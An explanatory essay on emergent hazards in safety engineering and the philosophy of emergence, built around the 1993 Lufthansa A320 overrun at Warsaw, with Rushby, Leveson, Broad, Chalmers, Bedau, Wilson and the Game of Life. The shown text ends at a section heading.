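# Emergent Hazards: Relative to a Model or Impossible to Anticipate?

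## What an emergent hazard is

An emergent hazard is a dangerous condition that arises from how the parts of a system interact with one another or with their surroundings, even though each part works as specified. Safety researchers disagree about whether a good enough analysis would always reveal such hazards beforehand or whether some are impossible to anticipate. The landing of a Lufthansa Airbus A320 at Warsaw on 14 September 1993 is among the best documented examples.

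### The Warsaw landing

Flight 2904 from Frankfurt carried 64 passengers and six crew. In its *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994), Poland's Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw reconstructed the landing second by second from the flight recorders.

An A320 slows down on the runway using ground spoilers, thrust reversers and wheel brakes. The spoilers are panels on top of the wing that rise to destroy lift, which puts the aircraft's weight on its wheels. The reversers turn the engines' thrust forwards. Spoilers or reversers that opened fully in flight could bring the aircraft down, so the braking logic kept them shut until sensors indicated that the aircraft was on the ground. The spoilers could open only if a load of at least 6,300 kg had compressed the shock absorber on each main landing gear, or if the wheels on both main gears were turning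 faster than 72 knots. The reversers could open only if both shock absorbers were compressed. The wheel brakes could work only once the wheels on both sides had reached 80 per cent of a reference speed calculated by a computer. The crew could not override the lock on the spoilers and reversers.

Earlier arrivals had reported windshear, a sudden change of wind, on the final approach. The airline's manual allowed up to 20 knots of extra speed in that case, as a reserve against losing lift, and the crew used it. The tower reported a wind from ahead and to the right, but a weather front was crossing the airport, and the aircraft touched down with a tailwind of about 18 knots, against a limit of 10. It had passed through 50 feet at 159 knots, though the reference speed for its weight was 130. The pilot banked to the right to counter the crosswind, so the right main gear touched the runway first.

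| Time | Metres from start of runway | Ground speed (knots) | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15:33:48 | 770 | 170 | Right main gear touches down |
| 15:33:51 | 1,028 | 164 | Nose gear touches down |
| 15:33:52 | 1,113 | 164 | Crew selects full reverse thrust; nothing happens |
| 15:33:57 | 1,525 | 154 | Left main gear compresses |
| 15:33:59 | 1,680 | 148 | Spoilers fully open |
| 15:34:02 | 1,900 | 132 | Full reverse thrust |
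| 15:34:19 | 2,800 | 72 | Aircraft leaves the runway |

For nine seconds, the aircraft rolled on two of its three legs with no braking device working. Clive Leyman, a former British Aerospace chief engineer who had worked on the A320's landing gear, explained why in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence* (1996). He estimated that at 152 knots the wings still carried 51.5 tonnes and left only 7.3 on the wheels, while the two shock absorbers needed a combined load of about 12.6 tonnes for the spoilers to open. Even if the aircraft had landed with its wings level, the spoilers would have stayed shut for about four seconds. Wheel speed could also have opened them, but the tyres, three of them badly worn, slid on a film of rainwater (aquaplaning) and never spun up.

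The left landing gear finally settled with 1,275 metres of runway remaining, and its compression unlocked the spoilers and reversers. The spoilers were fully open two seconds later, the reversers began to move after about three seconds, and the wheel brakes took hold after about four. This was too late to stop the aircraft on the runway, and it ran off the end and struck an embankment 90 metres beyond. One of the pilots and a passenger died.

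The Main Commission found the aircraft serviceable, and the braking logic had worked as its designers intended. The Commission named the crew's decisions as the cause, and listed the design of the braking system and gaps in the manual as influences on those decisions. It is therefore clearer that the machinery worked properly than that the crew acted properly, since they landed with far more tailwind than the manual permitted. The computer scientist Peter Ladkin (1996) defends the crew on the grounds that they added the extra speed their handbook allowed and prepared for the wind the tower had reported.

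### Contracts, models and proofs

Safety engineers define a hazard as a system state that can lead to a loss. At Warsaw, the hazard was an aircraft moving too fast to stop on the remaining runway. A causal scenario is a particular way a hazard comes about, and people may foresee the hazard but miss the scenario. A component is any part with its own specification, such as a strut, a program or a crew procedure.

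Engineers can write such a specification as a contract, in which the component guarantees certain behaviour as long as its surroundings meet stated assumptions. The spoiler logic guaranteed that spoilers would stay shut in the air and open on landing. This guarantee rested on the assumption that an aircraft which has landed has either weight on both main legs or wheels spinning on both. The crew's manual did not draw attention to that assumption. Ladkin (1995), in *Analysis of a Technical Description of the Airbus A320 Braking System*, examined the manual as though it were a formal specification, and the passage he quotes gives the trigger for a landing simply as touchdown of the main gear.

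Contracts let engineers reason about a system from its parts. *Composing Safe Systems* (2011), by John Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, describes the usual method. One proof establishes that component A delivers property p if its surroundings deliver q, and another that B delivers q if its surroundings deliver p. When A and B are combined, each becomes the other's surroundings, and under certain technical conditions the pair delivers both properties. Rushby points out that the method is hard to apply because designers who don't know about each other's work must have made matching assumptions.

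The argument also needs an environment model, which describes the runway, the weather, the pilots and anything else outside the system that the proof relies on. A formal proof is then a mathematical demonstration, often checked by computer, that every behaviour of the modelled system in the modelled environment has the stated property. If the model includes only dry runways, even a correct proof doesn't show that the system has that property on a flooded one.

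Ladkin identifies two limits of proof. A chain of designs and programs connects the requirements to the lowest-level description of the hardware, and a theorem prover can in principle check every link. But logic cannot guarantee that the physical parts will keep behaving as described, and no hard criterion establishes that the requirements are complete. Engineers have checklists and rules of thumb for finding missing requirements, some of them very good, but a list that passes every check may still lack an important one.

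In *On Emergent Misbehavior And How MILS Could Help*, Rushby (2013) distinguishes two ways a system can fail after its builders have verified it.

In one, the builders prove properties P, Q and R, and the system fails because it also needed a property S that nobody had written down. Had they tried to prove S, they would have found the fault. Rushby suggests that S is easy to miss when it is stated in terms that describe the whole system and have no counterpart in descriptions of its parts. He credits the researchers Black and Koopman with the observation that the main safety goal for a self-driving car might be to avoid a "collision", a word that means nothing in a specification of the brakes or the steering.

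The other pattern concerns a property that the builders did state and prove, but for too small a group of components. Write ‖ for "running together with" and ⊢ for "provably satisfies". The builders have shown that

A‖B ⊢ P and A‖C ⊢ Q.

They then run all three together, and some behaviour of C, perhaps the way it fails, disrupts the interaction between A and B. P no longer holds of A‖B‖C, although A and B behave correctly and C still does everything that Q required of it. The disruption need not travel along any channel in the design. Rushby mentions Concorde's tyres and fuel tanks, which did not interact until debris from a burst tyre led to the rupture of a tank in the crash of 2000. He says this pattern is why the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies only complete aeroplanes and engines.

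Rushby analysed a small design that illustrates the second pattern. Two identical processors carry out the same calculation, and a checker shuts both down if their answers differ. The obvious weakness is that both processors might fail in the same way. Rushby gave an abstract version of the design to a model checker, a program that searches for behaviours that violate a stated property, and it found a less obvious case in which both processors work correctly. The part that distributes the input, which may be just a solder joint, sends them two different wrong values. These happen to produce the same wrong answer, so the checker does not shut the processors down. Once someone has seen the problem, it is easy to fix by comparing the inputs as well.

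The Warsaw case has roughly the same structure. Let A be the braking logic, B the landing gear, and P the property that the braking devices open promptly after touchdown. At ordinary landing speeds, A and B together satisfy P. Let C be the windshear procedure, which adds speed to protect the approach. The added speed keeps weight off the landing gear. Leyman calculated that the logic would work up to 23 knots above the normal approach speed. The airline's manual allowed an extra 20 knots, which left a margin of three for gusts, and Airbus's manual allowed 15.

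### Four claims in one word

People who call a hazard emergent may be making any of four claims, and the word slides easily from the weakest to the strongest:

1. The hazard belongs to no single component.
2. It does not follow from the models of the components in use at the time.
3. The analysts did not foresee it.
4. Nobody could have foreseen it.

The Warsaw overrun satisfies the first. Leyman calculated where the aircraft would have stopped on the 2,800-metre runway under different conditions. If one main leg and the nose leg had been enough to trigger braking, as on the larger A330 and A340, it would have stopped after 2,745 metres. Without aquaplaning it would have stopped after about 2,350 metres, and with speed and tailwind inside the airline's limits, after 2,225 metres. Changing any one of the braking logic, the runway surface or the flying would have prevented the overrun, and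 Leyman thought it unhelpful to single one out.

A looser test for being on the ground would also have carried risks. On another Lufthansa A320, at Hamburg in 2008, the flight controls switched to "ground" mode when one main landing gear leg briefly touched the runway in a strong crosswind. The switch halved the aileron movement available to the pilot while the aircraft was still in the air, and German investigators concluded that this partial loss of control contributed to a wing striking the ground (FlightGlobal, 2010).

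The second claim is also true, but only because of its last few words. A description of the braking logic that covers strut loads and wheel speeds but omits lift and standing water does not imply a nine-second delay. Once lift and water are included, the delay can be calculated. In Leyman's model, which used some inputs he called "guesstimated", the aircraft slowed to 70 knots at 2,828 metres, compared with the actual figure of 2,830 metres.

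The evidence on the third claim is thinner. Airlines and manufacturers foresaw the hazard of overruns, which is why manuals contain tables of landing distances. Whether they foresaw this scenario is less clear. About two months after the crash, The Independent's *Air landing systems may be flawed* quoted preliminary findings of a "previously unknown problem" in the design of the automatic brakes, while an Airbus spokesman denied any design fault and called the event unique. The article relied partly on an unnamed source and appeared before the official report. Ladkin adds that engineers had modified the A320's gear and braking system 18 months to two years before the accident and had not regarded the changes as a safety issue. They seem to have worked on the relevant part of the aircraft without this landing scenario in mind.

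The fourth claim fails because aeronautical engineers before 1993 already understood lift at a given speed, the load needed to compress a strut and the behaviour of worn tyres on water. A team that combined these could have calculated the delay. Leyman, however, knew from the accident which quantities to combine. His success shows that somebody could have foreseen the scenario, but not that a competent review would have. Ladkin remarks that it took a chief engineer "and a lot of hindsight" even to notice how far the handbook's landing distances fell short.

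There are three positions on what an emergent hazard is. Rushby holds that emergence is relative to a model. On this view, a failure is emergent if current theories and models do not yet explain it, but a richer model would. Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer known for applying systems theory to safety, holds that emergent hazards are real properties of the whole system and that system-level analysis can usually predict them. She does not claim that it can predict them all, and writes in *Safety III* (Leveson 2020) that in 40 years she has never met an engineer who believed that everything can be foreseen and prevented. The third position is that no finite model, however rich, can capture every hazard. The sociologist Charles Perrow and the safety scientist Erik Hollnagel come closest to this position. Perrow argued that accidents are normal in tightly coupled systems with complex interactions,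 and Hollnagel regards many modern systems as too intractable to describe in full.

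## Weak and strong emergence in philosophy

Whether anyone could have foreseen a hazard depends partly on whether the behaviour of a whole follows from facts about its parts. Philosophers have debated that question since the 1840s, mostly in relation to chemistry, life and the mind. They usually distinguish weak emergence, where the behaviour of the whole follows from facts about the parts but is hard to predict, from strong emergence, where it does not follow at all. If a hazard were strongly emergent, no one could deduce it beforehand, even with complete knowledge of the parts and unlimited computing power.

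### From Mill to Broad

John Stuart Mill noticed in 1843 that the influences at work in a living body do not simply add up the way forces do in mechanics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties*, he concluded that living things obey laws that supplement those of physics without replacing them.

The word "emergent" came from another Victorian writer, George Henry Lewes. In *Resultants and Emergents* (1875), he called an effect a resultant if its causes remain visible in it. A planet's orbit is a resultant because it visibly combines motion along a straight line with motion towards the sun. Water was an emergent because nobody could trace how oxygen and hydrogen turn into it. Lewes hoped that a mathematical formula would one day describe the process, and he thought water would count as emergent only until then. For Lewes, emergence therefore depends on the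 state of knowledge, as it does for Rushby and for Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim, who argued for this view in 1948.

The Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad wanted a definition that scientific progress could not overturn in this way. Broad (1925), in *Mechanism and Its Alternatives*, considers parts A, B and C in an arrangement R, and writes the whole as R(A,B,C). A property of the whole is emergent if two things are true of it:

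- Every whole with parts of the same kinds in the same arrangement has the property, so the parts and their arrangement completely determine it.
- Nobody could deduce the property, even in theory, from full knowledge of A, B and C on their own and in wholes with other arrangements.

Broad's example was common salt. As far as chemists knew in 1925, they could not deduce its behaviour from sodium alone, from chlorine alone, or from compounds containing only one of the two, such as sodium sulphate and silver chloride, so they had to examine salt itself. Broad admitted that the example was not conclusive, since people disagreed about whether anything was emergent in his sense.

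Broad used two taps to explain why the definition mentions other wholes. Someone who has measured the flow from each tap separately still does not know how much water they will deliver together, because each may deliver less if both draw on the same pipe. Any prediction about a whole therefore needs a law of composition, a rule for combining the separate behaviours, and people learn such rules by observing other wholes. A man who has never seen a clock can work out what one will do, because he has learned elsewhere how springs and rigid bodies behave. For an emergent property, there is no such general rule. Each kind of whole has its own law, which scientists can discover only by studying that kind of whole.

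To distinguish this from ordinary ignorance, Broad imagined a "mathematical archangel" who can do any calculation and see the structure of atoms directly. If chemistry is mechanistic, the archangel can work out that nitrogen and hydrogen combine into ammonia, in what proportions, and that the gas dissolves readily in water. If chemistry is emergent, he has to observe a sample to learn these things. Broad thought the archangel could not predict what ammonia smells like in either case, only the changes it would cause in the nose and nerves.

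Within a few years quantum theory had begun to explain chemical bonds, and Broad's chemical examples became much less convincing. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an unresolved argument over whether the quantum constituents of a molecule fully determine its shape. The philosopher Robin Hendry thinks they may not, and Eric Scerri replies that Hendry has overlooked the molecule's interaction with its surroundings.

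### Three modern definitions

The philosopher of mind David Chalmers thought that people were using "emergence" for two different ideas. In *Varieties of Emergence*, Chalmers (2002) calls a phenomenon strongly emergent if nobody could deduce the truths about it, even in principle, from truths about the lower level. He calls it weakly emergent if it is merely unexpected, given the principles that govern the lower level. He sees consciousness as the only clear case of strong emergence. He argues that a colour-blind scientist who knew every physical fact about the brain could still not deduce what it is like to see red. He thinks chemistry, biology and economics contain many surprising phenomena but no strongly emergent ones.

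The philosopher Mark Bedau defined weak emergence in *Weak Emergence* (1997) for systems whose parts change from moment to moment according to a fixed rule. A large-scale state of such a system is weakly emergent if it can be derived from the rule and the external conditions, but only by simulation, which means applying the rule step after step. The definition doesn't mention surprise, and a state can meet it whether or not anyone has found the derivation. A calculator of superhuman speed would finish sooner than a person but would still have to go through the steps.

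In *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, Bedau later added a much broader category, nominal emergence. It covers any property that a whole can have and its parts cannot, such as the transparency of a cup of water. People who say only that a hazard belongs to no single component are claiming nominal emergence, which hardly anyone disputes.

Jessica Wilson, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, leaves prediction out altogether and asks what a feature can cause. Wilson (2024), in *Précis of Metaphysical Emergence*, uses "power" for any contribution that a feature makes to an effect. A magnet attracts pins because it is magnetic, and it falls when dropped because it has mass. Let S be a feature of a whole, and P the feature of the arranged parts on which S depends at that moment. Then:

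- S is strongly emergent if it has at least one power that P does not have.
- S is weakly emergent if it has some of P's powers but not all of them, and none besides.

Wilson uses thirst to illustrate how a whole can be independent of its parts by having fewer powers than they do. A thirsty person's brain is in some exact physical state, which can have many effects. Had that state been slightly different, the person would still have been thirsty and would still have reached for the drink. So it was the thirst, rather than the exact arrangement of neurons, that made the difference.

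### A worked example

The Game of Life, devised by the mathematician John Conway, is a standard test case for these definitions because its rules are so short. It runs on a grid of square cells, each alive or dead, and each cell has eight neighbours. All the cells change together, one step at a time:

- A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its neighbours are alive.
- A live cell survives if two or three of its neighbours are alive, and otherwise dies.

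Suppose the game starts from a filled square of nine live cells. Each corner cell has three live neighbours and survives. The cell in the middle of each side has five and the centre cell has eight, so these five cells die. Just outside each side, one dead cell touches three live ones and comes alive. That gives step 1, and the same procedure gives the rest:

```
step 0    step 1    step 2    step 3    step 4    step 5
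.......   .......   .......   .......   ...#...   ..###..
.......   ...#...   ...#...   ..###..   ..###..   .......
..###..   ..#.#..   ..###..   .#...#.   .#.#.#.   #.....#
..###..   .#...#.   .##.##.   .#...#.   ###.###   #.....#
..###..   ..#.#..   ..###..   .#...#.   .#.#.#.   #.....#
.......   ...#...   ...#...   ..###..   ..###..   .......
.......   .......   .......   .......   ...#...   ..###..
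9 cells   8 cells   12 cells  12 cells  20 cells  12 cells
```

At step 5 the pattern has broken into four separate rows of three. Each row then turns 90 degrees at every step, so step 7 is the same as step 5 and the cycle repeats forever.

A player can know some of this without running the game. The rules treat every direction alike, so a symmetrical start must stay symmetrical. But a symmetrical pattern could still die out or grow forever, and the number of live cells shows no trend to extrapolate. A filled square of four cells looks like a smaller version of the starting pattern, but it never changes.

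This example suggests that a richer model does not always remove the surprise. The rules and the starting square already determine everything, so no variable is missing. The player who is surprised at step 5 had a complete model but had not yet run it.

Running nine cells for five steps takes a few minutes with a pencil, but other small patterns take far longer. Bedau discusses the R pentomino, a connected group of five cells that throws off debris in every direction. After 150 steps it includes three square blocks and two gliders, which are five-cell patterns that move one cell diagonally every four steps. Bedau knew of no way to find out whether it would grow forever except to let it run, and it stops growing after 1,103 steps.

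### Where the definitions disagree

None of the three philosophers finds strong emergence in the Game of Life, because everything in it follows from the rules. They disagree about whether and why a glider is weakly emergent.

For Chalmers it is, because someone who had only read the rules would not expect such a thing. An experienced player would, however, and Chalmers concedes that much depends on how one understands "unexpected". In an older note he attached to the paper, he calls emergence a psychological property, which depends partly on what an observer finds interesting and hard to work out.

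The later position of a lone glider, unlike the growth of the R pentomino, does not seem to meet Bedau's definition of weak emergence. Once a player has followed the glider through four steps, they can use arithmetic to find its position at any later time without simulating the steps in between. After 4,000 steps, for example, it will be 1,000 cells further along the diagonal.

Wilson denies that the need for simulation settles whether a pattern is emergent. A reductionist can agree that a pattern is laborious to calculate and still insist that it is nothing more than cells. She thinks gliders may be weakly emergent because they have fewer degrees of freedom, the independent quantities needed to specify a state, than the cells that make them up. One can specify a glider by its position, direction and phase in its cycle, without describing the individual cells. On this account, whether a glider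 is weakly emergent does not depend on how surprising it is or how long it takes to compute.

Chalmers and Bedau would also classify consciousness differently if it is strongly emergent. Chalmers expects strongly emergent phenomena to be weakly emergent as well, since phenomena that nobody can deduce will usually be unexpected. Bedau treats the two categories as mutually exclusive, because weakly emergent phenomena must be derivable from the parts and strongly emergent ones are not.

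Other philosophers doubt that simulation is the right test. Berenstain, in *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, argues that a weakly emergent state must also be compressible, meaning that a description shorter than a full list of its details can capture it. *Setting the Demons Loose* disputes the link between simulation and prediction, arguing that a process is not necessarily unpredictable or emergent just because there is no shortcut to running it.

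Weak emergence poses different problems for safety work under Chalmers's and Bedau's definitions. A scenario can be weakly emergent in Chalmers's sense because the review team lacked experience, and a more experienced team might have expected it. If it is weakly emergent in Bedau's sense, experience alone will not reveal it. Someone has to think of the right case and then simulate or test it. Chaotic systems are one source of such scenarios, though Bedau finds weak emergence in complex systems of every kind.

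### Kim's argument and a reply

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim made the most influential objection to the idea that wholes have causal powers of their own. He was writing about the mind, and his argument is easiest to follow with a mental example. Suppose that a woman's thirst makes her reach for a glass of water.

1. Her thirst depends on the state of her brain at that moment.
2. The thirst is real, is distinct from the brain state, and causes her arm to move.
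3. Every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause. The movement of her arm therefore has one, presumably the same brain state.
4. The movement then has two separate causes, each sufficient without the other.

Double causes like this do occur, for example when two people throw stones that hit a window at the same instant. Kim did not believe that this happens every time somebody acts on a thought. He therefore gave up the claim that thirst is distinct from the brain state. In his view, thirst is that brain state, so it has no powers of its own.

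The same reasoning applies to machines. At Warsaw, the loads on the struts and the speeds of the wheels were enough to keep the spoilers shut, so if "the system as a whole" also kept them shut, it was a redundant cause.

Wilson's weak emergence is one way to avoid saying that the whole and its parts each cause the same effect separately. On this view, every power of the whole is also a power of the arranged parts, so only one power produces the effect. Leveson's claim that hazards are real properties of the whole system requires only weak emergence. She can hold that an unsafe state belongs to the aircraft, the runway and the crew together without claiming that combining them adds a new force.

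Strong emergentists take a bolder course and reject step 3. On their view some physical effects have no sufficient physical cause at the lower level, because the whole contributes something that the parts do not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out a version by Timothy O'Connor and Hong Yu Wong. They suggest that particles have dispositions which stay latent until the particles form the right structure, and which then jointly produce a feature with new powers. An observer who knew all about the universe before any such structure had formed would have no inkling of them. (Critics object that these powers then belong to the parts after all, which philosophers call the collapse problem.)

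There is some precedent for this in physics. Wilson points out that physicists accepted the weak nuclear interaction after certain radioactive decays appeared to break conservation laws. The basic equations don't rule out a further force either, since they take whatever forces exist as input. The strong emergentist's position is therefore coherent, but the evidence for it is thin. The philosopher Brian McLaughlin wrote in 1992 that there was not a scintilla of evidence. Wilson considers that an overstatement, but she too finds little support at present for strong emergence in complex systems without minds. In 1997 Bedau complained that philosophers who wanted a scientific example kept citing the same two authors from about 25 years earlier.

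### Does any engineering hazard need strong emergence?

If an accident involved strong emergence, investigators who had correctly combined all the known forces on the parts would still be unable to explain some of what happened. The Warsaw accident left no such gap, since Leyman's estimate from known physics closely matched the actual landing. Engineers had learned that physics from other aircraft and other runways, which Broad's definition allows.

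Broad named artificial machines as the most obvious examples of wholes whose behaviour people can deduce. Lewes made a similar exception for "ideal constructions", whose factors are accurately defined, but he warned that we never know all the factors of real things with complete accuracy. This warning applies well to engineering. A braking system is an ideal construction on paper, but engineers can't know exactly every factor that affects it on a flooded runway with worn tyres.

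Software gives no better support for strong emergence. Chalmers borrows an example from the writer Douglas Hofstadter, in which an operating system becomes overloaded at around 35 users. That number need not appear anywhere in the program, but it follows from the program and the workload, though it might be very hard to work out in advance.

Even strong emergence would keep a hazard hidden only until someone tested the first instance. Suppose a factory makes a new chemical compound that is explosive. If Broad was right about chemistry, no calculation from the elements could have revealed the danger, but a laboratory test of a small sample could. Broad also observed that a law of this sort, once discovered, is as useful for prediction and control as any other.

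People are a harder case, because crews and operators are part of the systems they run. If consciousness is strongly emergent and affects what people do, nobody could deduce a pilot's decisions from the physics of the pilot's brain. Chalmers does not know whether consciousness affects behavior. Wilson argues that some human free will is strongly emergent. Safety analysts can leave the question open, since they do not try to derive decisions from neurons. They learn how crews behave by watching them and reading their procedures. For example, the extra speed at Warsaw was in the airline's manual.

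Wilson also considers whether artifacts could be strongly emergent. The best argument she finds is that human minds and social practices give artifacts their functions. If that argument succeeded, it might apply to the idea of a loss, which depends on what people value, but it would not apply to how long the spoilers stayed shut.

None of the machine hazards considered here depends on strong emergence. Anyone who says that a hazard was impossible to anticipate has to give another reason, such as the amount of computation needed to simulate every case or the difficulty of thinking of the right one.

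### Two vocabularies

An engineer may find little about machines in a philosophical reference work's entry on emergence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry excludes artifacts because their identity depends on human language and practice, and it refers readers to a separate entry on them.

The *Guide to the Systems Engineering Body of Knowledge* (SEBoK), the systems engineers' own online reference work, causes more confusion because it uses the philosophers' words with other meanings. Its article *Emergence*, by Adcock, Jackson and colleagues, adopts a scheme from the complexity researcher Scott Page.

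| Term | Meaning in SEBoK | Usual meaning in philosophy |
|---|---|---|
| Simple emergence | A predictable result of combining parts in an ordered system, such as controlled flight | No standard meaning; close to nominal emergence |
| Weak emergence | Behaviour that the designers expect and allow for, though they cannot predict its level from the parts alone | Behaviour that follows from the parts but is unexpected, or derivable only by simulation |
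| Strong emergence | Behaviour that nobody expects until a simulation, a test or real operation reveals it | Behaviour that nobody could deduce from the parts, even in principle |

In the SEBoK, Adcock and colleagues use the 2003 blackout in the United States and Canada as their example of strong emergence, and they attribute the cascade of shutdowns to the design of the power system. Chalmers would call an unexpected cascade weakly emergent, since it follows from the design and state of the network. Adcock and colleagues also mention properties that nobody can derive from the parts, such as consciousness, but add that many people see limited value in that idea for engineering.

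Some complexity scientists also use "strong emergence" more broadly than Chalmers does. Schmickl (2022), in *Strong Emergence Arising from Weak Emergence*, tried to predict large-scale properties of the Game of Life. A model built up from the cell level failed, while simple large-scale models succeeded once he had fitted them to simulation data. But those simulations applied only Conway's rules, so the properties are deducible from the rules and not strongly emergent by Chalmers's definition.

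The mismatch can mislead both philosophers and engineers. SEBoK warns that strong emergence is especially likely in a "system of systems", a combination of systems that were designed to operate independently. A philosopher might think this means that such combinations break the laws of physics. Bedau calls strong emergence scientifically irrelevant, and an engineer might think he is dismissing failures such as blackouts.

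## The case that emergence is relative to a model

Rushby's view that emergence is relative to a model has a precise forerunner in 1940s philosophy. Mathematicians have since built small examples in which adding detail to the model removes a surprise, and the surprise returns when the system has a part the model lacks.

### Hempel and Oppenheim's definition

In *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, Hempel and Oppenheim (1948) treat explanation and prediction as the same kind of argument. Both derive a statement about an event from general laws and prior conditions, and they differ only in whether the event has already happened. An explanation is therefore fully adequate only if someone could have used it beforehand to predict the event. One of their examples is the explanation that a car overturned "because" a tyre blew out at high speed. This explanation falls short because nobody could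 have predicted the accident from the blowout and the speed alone.

They then apply this standard to emergence. Earlier writers had called the transparency of water emergent because nobody could predict it from hydrogen and oxygen. Hempel and Oppenheim reply that such a claim has no definite meaning until the speaker has specified three things:

- **The parts (Pt).** The volume of a brick wall is the sum of the volumes of its bricks, but not of its molecules.
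- **The attributes of the parts (G).** The voltages of several batteries do not determine the voltage of the whole set unless one also knows how the batteries are connected.
- **The theory (T).** Strips of copper and zinc in sulphuric acid produce a current in a wire that joins them. A theory that includes laws about batteries predicts the current, and a theory without them does not.

A characteristic of a whole is then emergent relative to T, Pt and G if nobody can deduce it, using T, from a description of the parts that covers every attribute in G.

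Kurt Grelling, a logician who had discussed emergence with the two men by letter, saw why a list of attributes was needed. If "all the properties of the parts" really means all of them, nothing is ever emergent. One property of hydrogen is that it forms a transparent liquid when it combines suitably with oxygen, and anyone who knows this can deduce that water is transparent. A claim of emergence therefore needs a list that leaves such facts out.

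The Warsaw landing fits the definition well. For the same aircraft, the nine-second delay is emergent relative to a list G that leaves out lift and standing water, but not relative to one that includes them.

Hempel and Oppenheim also considered the objection that some phenomena are emergent absolutely, because nobody could have predicted them before they first occurred. Broad had thought this about chemical compounds. Their main counterexample is germanium, which Dmitri Mendeleev predicted in 1871 from regularities among the known elements, along with several of its properties and those of some of its compounds. Chemists did not discover it until 1886. Physicists likewise predicted the explosion of the atomic bomb before anyone had set one off. Hempel and Oppenheim concluded that emergence reflects how much people know at a given time, and that a phenomenon can later lose its emergent status.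 They also thought that belief in absolute unpredictability encouraged "an attitude of resignation" among scientists.

Germanium and the bomb refute the claim that nobody can ever predict something unprecedented. They do not establish that somebody always can.

Robert Rosen, a theoretical biologist, proposed a related idea in the 1980s. He described emergence as what happens when a system's behaviour departs from that of a model of it. Peter Cariani developed this into a definition he called emergence relative to a model. An observer models a device, predicts what it will do next, and watches. As long as the predictions hold, nothing emergent has happened, however intricate the behaviour looks. If the observer has to change the model to keep predicting, the device has become emergent relative to the old model. By this test, the nine-cell pattern in the Game of Life is not emergent for someone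 whose model consists of the rules, because the grid always follows them. Bedau's definition can give the opposite answer, since it depends on whether the player has to run the game.

Hempel and Oppenheim ask what follows from a description of a system, while Rosen and Cariani compare the description with what the system then does. Engineers usually discover hazards by making this kind of comparison.

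### Rushby's traffic jams

Rushby illustrates the engineering version with traffic. Jams seem to happen to a road as a whole, and a model of individual cars may not produce them at first. He accounts for them by adding one rule, that faster cars in heavy traffic cannot overtake slower ones and so have to brake. More sophisticated models also predict phantom traffic jams, waves of braking that no accident or obstruction causes. In Rushby's terms, finding the rule changed jams from emergent to resultant.

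He presents this as a case where extra detail explains "even strong emergence", but he uses that phrase for cases where it is not obvious that anyone can compute the behaviour of the whole from the parts. Broad and Chalmers require that nobody could deduce it even in principle, so the traffic models are not evidence against strong emergence in their sense. In the earlier version of *On Emergent Misbehavior*, Rushby described all emergence as relative to our models, but in the 2013 version he limited the claim to weak emergence.

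Rushby adds that people can sometimes predict an emergent quality without being able to explain it from the parts. Chemists had working theories long before quantum mechanics, and engineers still use Boyle's law although physicists can derive the behaviour of gases from molecules. A road authority could learn from traffic counts when jams form, without modelling individual drivers. People may therefore be able to foresee a hazard even if they cannot explain it from the system's components.

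Rushby thinks that when a complex system fails in a way its designers did not predict, the cause is always ignorance of the requirements, of what the components can do or of how they can interact. He suspects that the word "emergence" adds "more glitter than substance".

### The collapse problem

Grelling's solution was to leave certain properties off the list. The philosopher Elanor Taylor doubts there is a principled way to decide which ones. She has developed this "collapse problem" in papers since 2015. *Collapsing Strong Emergence's Collapse Problem* (Fritzman, 2024) reviews the debate and proposes an answer.

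Taylor's target is strong emergence, including Broad's version, which requires that nobody could deduce the property from the parts. Take the fact that common salt dissolves in water:

1. Sodium, even in isolation, has the property of forming a water-soluble compound when it combines with chlorine in the right relation. Chlorine has a matching property.
2. Full knowledge of sodium and chlorine includes these two properties.
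3. Someone with full knowledge could therefore deduce that salt dissolves in water.
4. By Broad's own criterion, the solubility of salt is not emergent.

The same steps work for any property of any whole. Taylor proposes replacing strong emergence with "explanatory emergence". A property is emergent in this sense as long as there is no available explanation of why parts of that kind, in that relation, always produce it. The property stops being emergent once an explanation becomes available, so her account is close to Hempel and Oppenheim's.

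A defender of Broad can object that the first step assumes something chemists had to learn by experiment. Once they had learned it, they could easily add it to the description of sodium. One could do the same for Warsaw by describing the braking logic as disposed to keep the spoilers shut for nine seconds after a fast, banked landing on a flooded runway. The delay would then follow from a description of one component. But nobody could have written that description without first calculating the delay or seeing it happen.

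In 2017, Umut Baysan and Jessica Wilson replied to Taylor with four ways to avoid attributing a whole's new power to its parts. Taylor rejected all of them.

| Baysan and Wilson's reply | Taylor's answer |
|---|---|
| The parts have the power only indirectly, as preconditions for the feature of the whole that has it directly. | There is no independent reason to accept this distinction between direct and indirect powers. |
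| The parts have only a "lightweight" disposition to bring the feature about, while the whole has a substantial one. | The parts and the whole still have the same power, even if they manifest it differently. |
| A power is new relative to a set of fundamental forces if those forces alone do not ground it. | This requires a way of telling powers apart, and it is unclear whether falling and diving involve one power or two. |
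| A strongly emergent property belongs to a new object, distinct from the physical parts. | This assumes more than the other replies, and it chooses the cases first and the criteria afterwards. |

Fritzman expects neither side to win this exchange. The reply about forces is the closest to Hempel and Oppenheim's view because it also makes novelty relative to a stated list, though Hempel and Oppenheim list what people know and Baysan and Wilson list forces of nature.

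Fritzman himself answers that the collapse problem treats the relation between the parts as fixed when it can vary enormously. Under ordinary conditions, sodium and chlorine form one stable compound. At about 200,000 to 2 million times atmospheric pressure, they can also form others, such as NaCl₃ and Na₃Cl. To rule out strong emergence everywhere, an ideal reasoner would need to know how everything combines with everything else under every possible condition. Fritzman cites estimates that the universe contains between about 6 × 10⁸⁰ and 10¹²³ bits of information. He argues that the reasoner would plausibly need more than this, and more time than the universe has existed, and concludes that strong emergence is everywhere.

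The numbers make this argument look stronger than it is. Fritzman gives figures for the information that exists but none for the information required. He also concedes that a deduction may succeed in any particular case, and safety analysts study particular systems rather than everything that could exist. The high-pressure salts count against him, because the chemists predicted them by computer before making them.

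Fritzman's critics object that a property can be deducible even if no physical being could deduce it. He replies that the deductions would require more information than the universe can hold, and that a reasoner free of physical limits would not be physical. But Chalmers deliberately ignores such limits when he says "in principle." So what Fritzman defends as strong emergence is closer to a shortage of information and time, which engineers also face on a much smaller scale.

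### Making a surprise disappear and return

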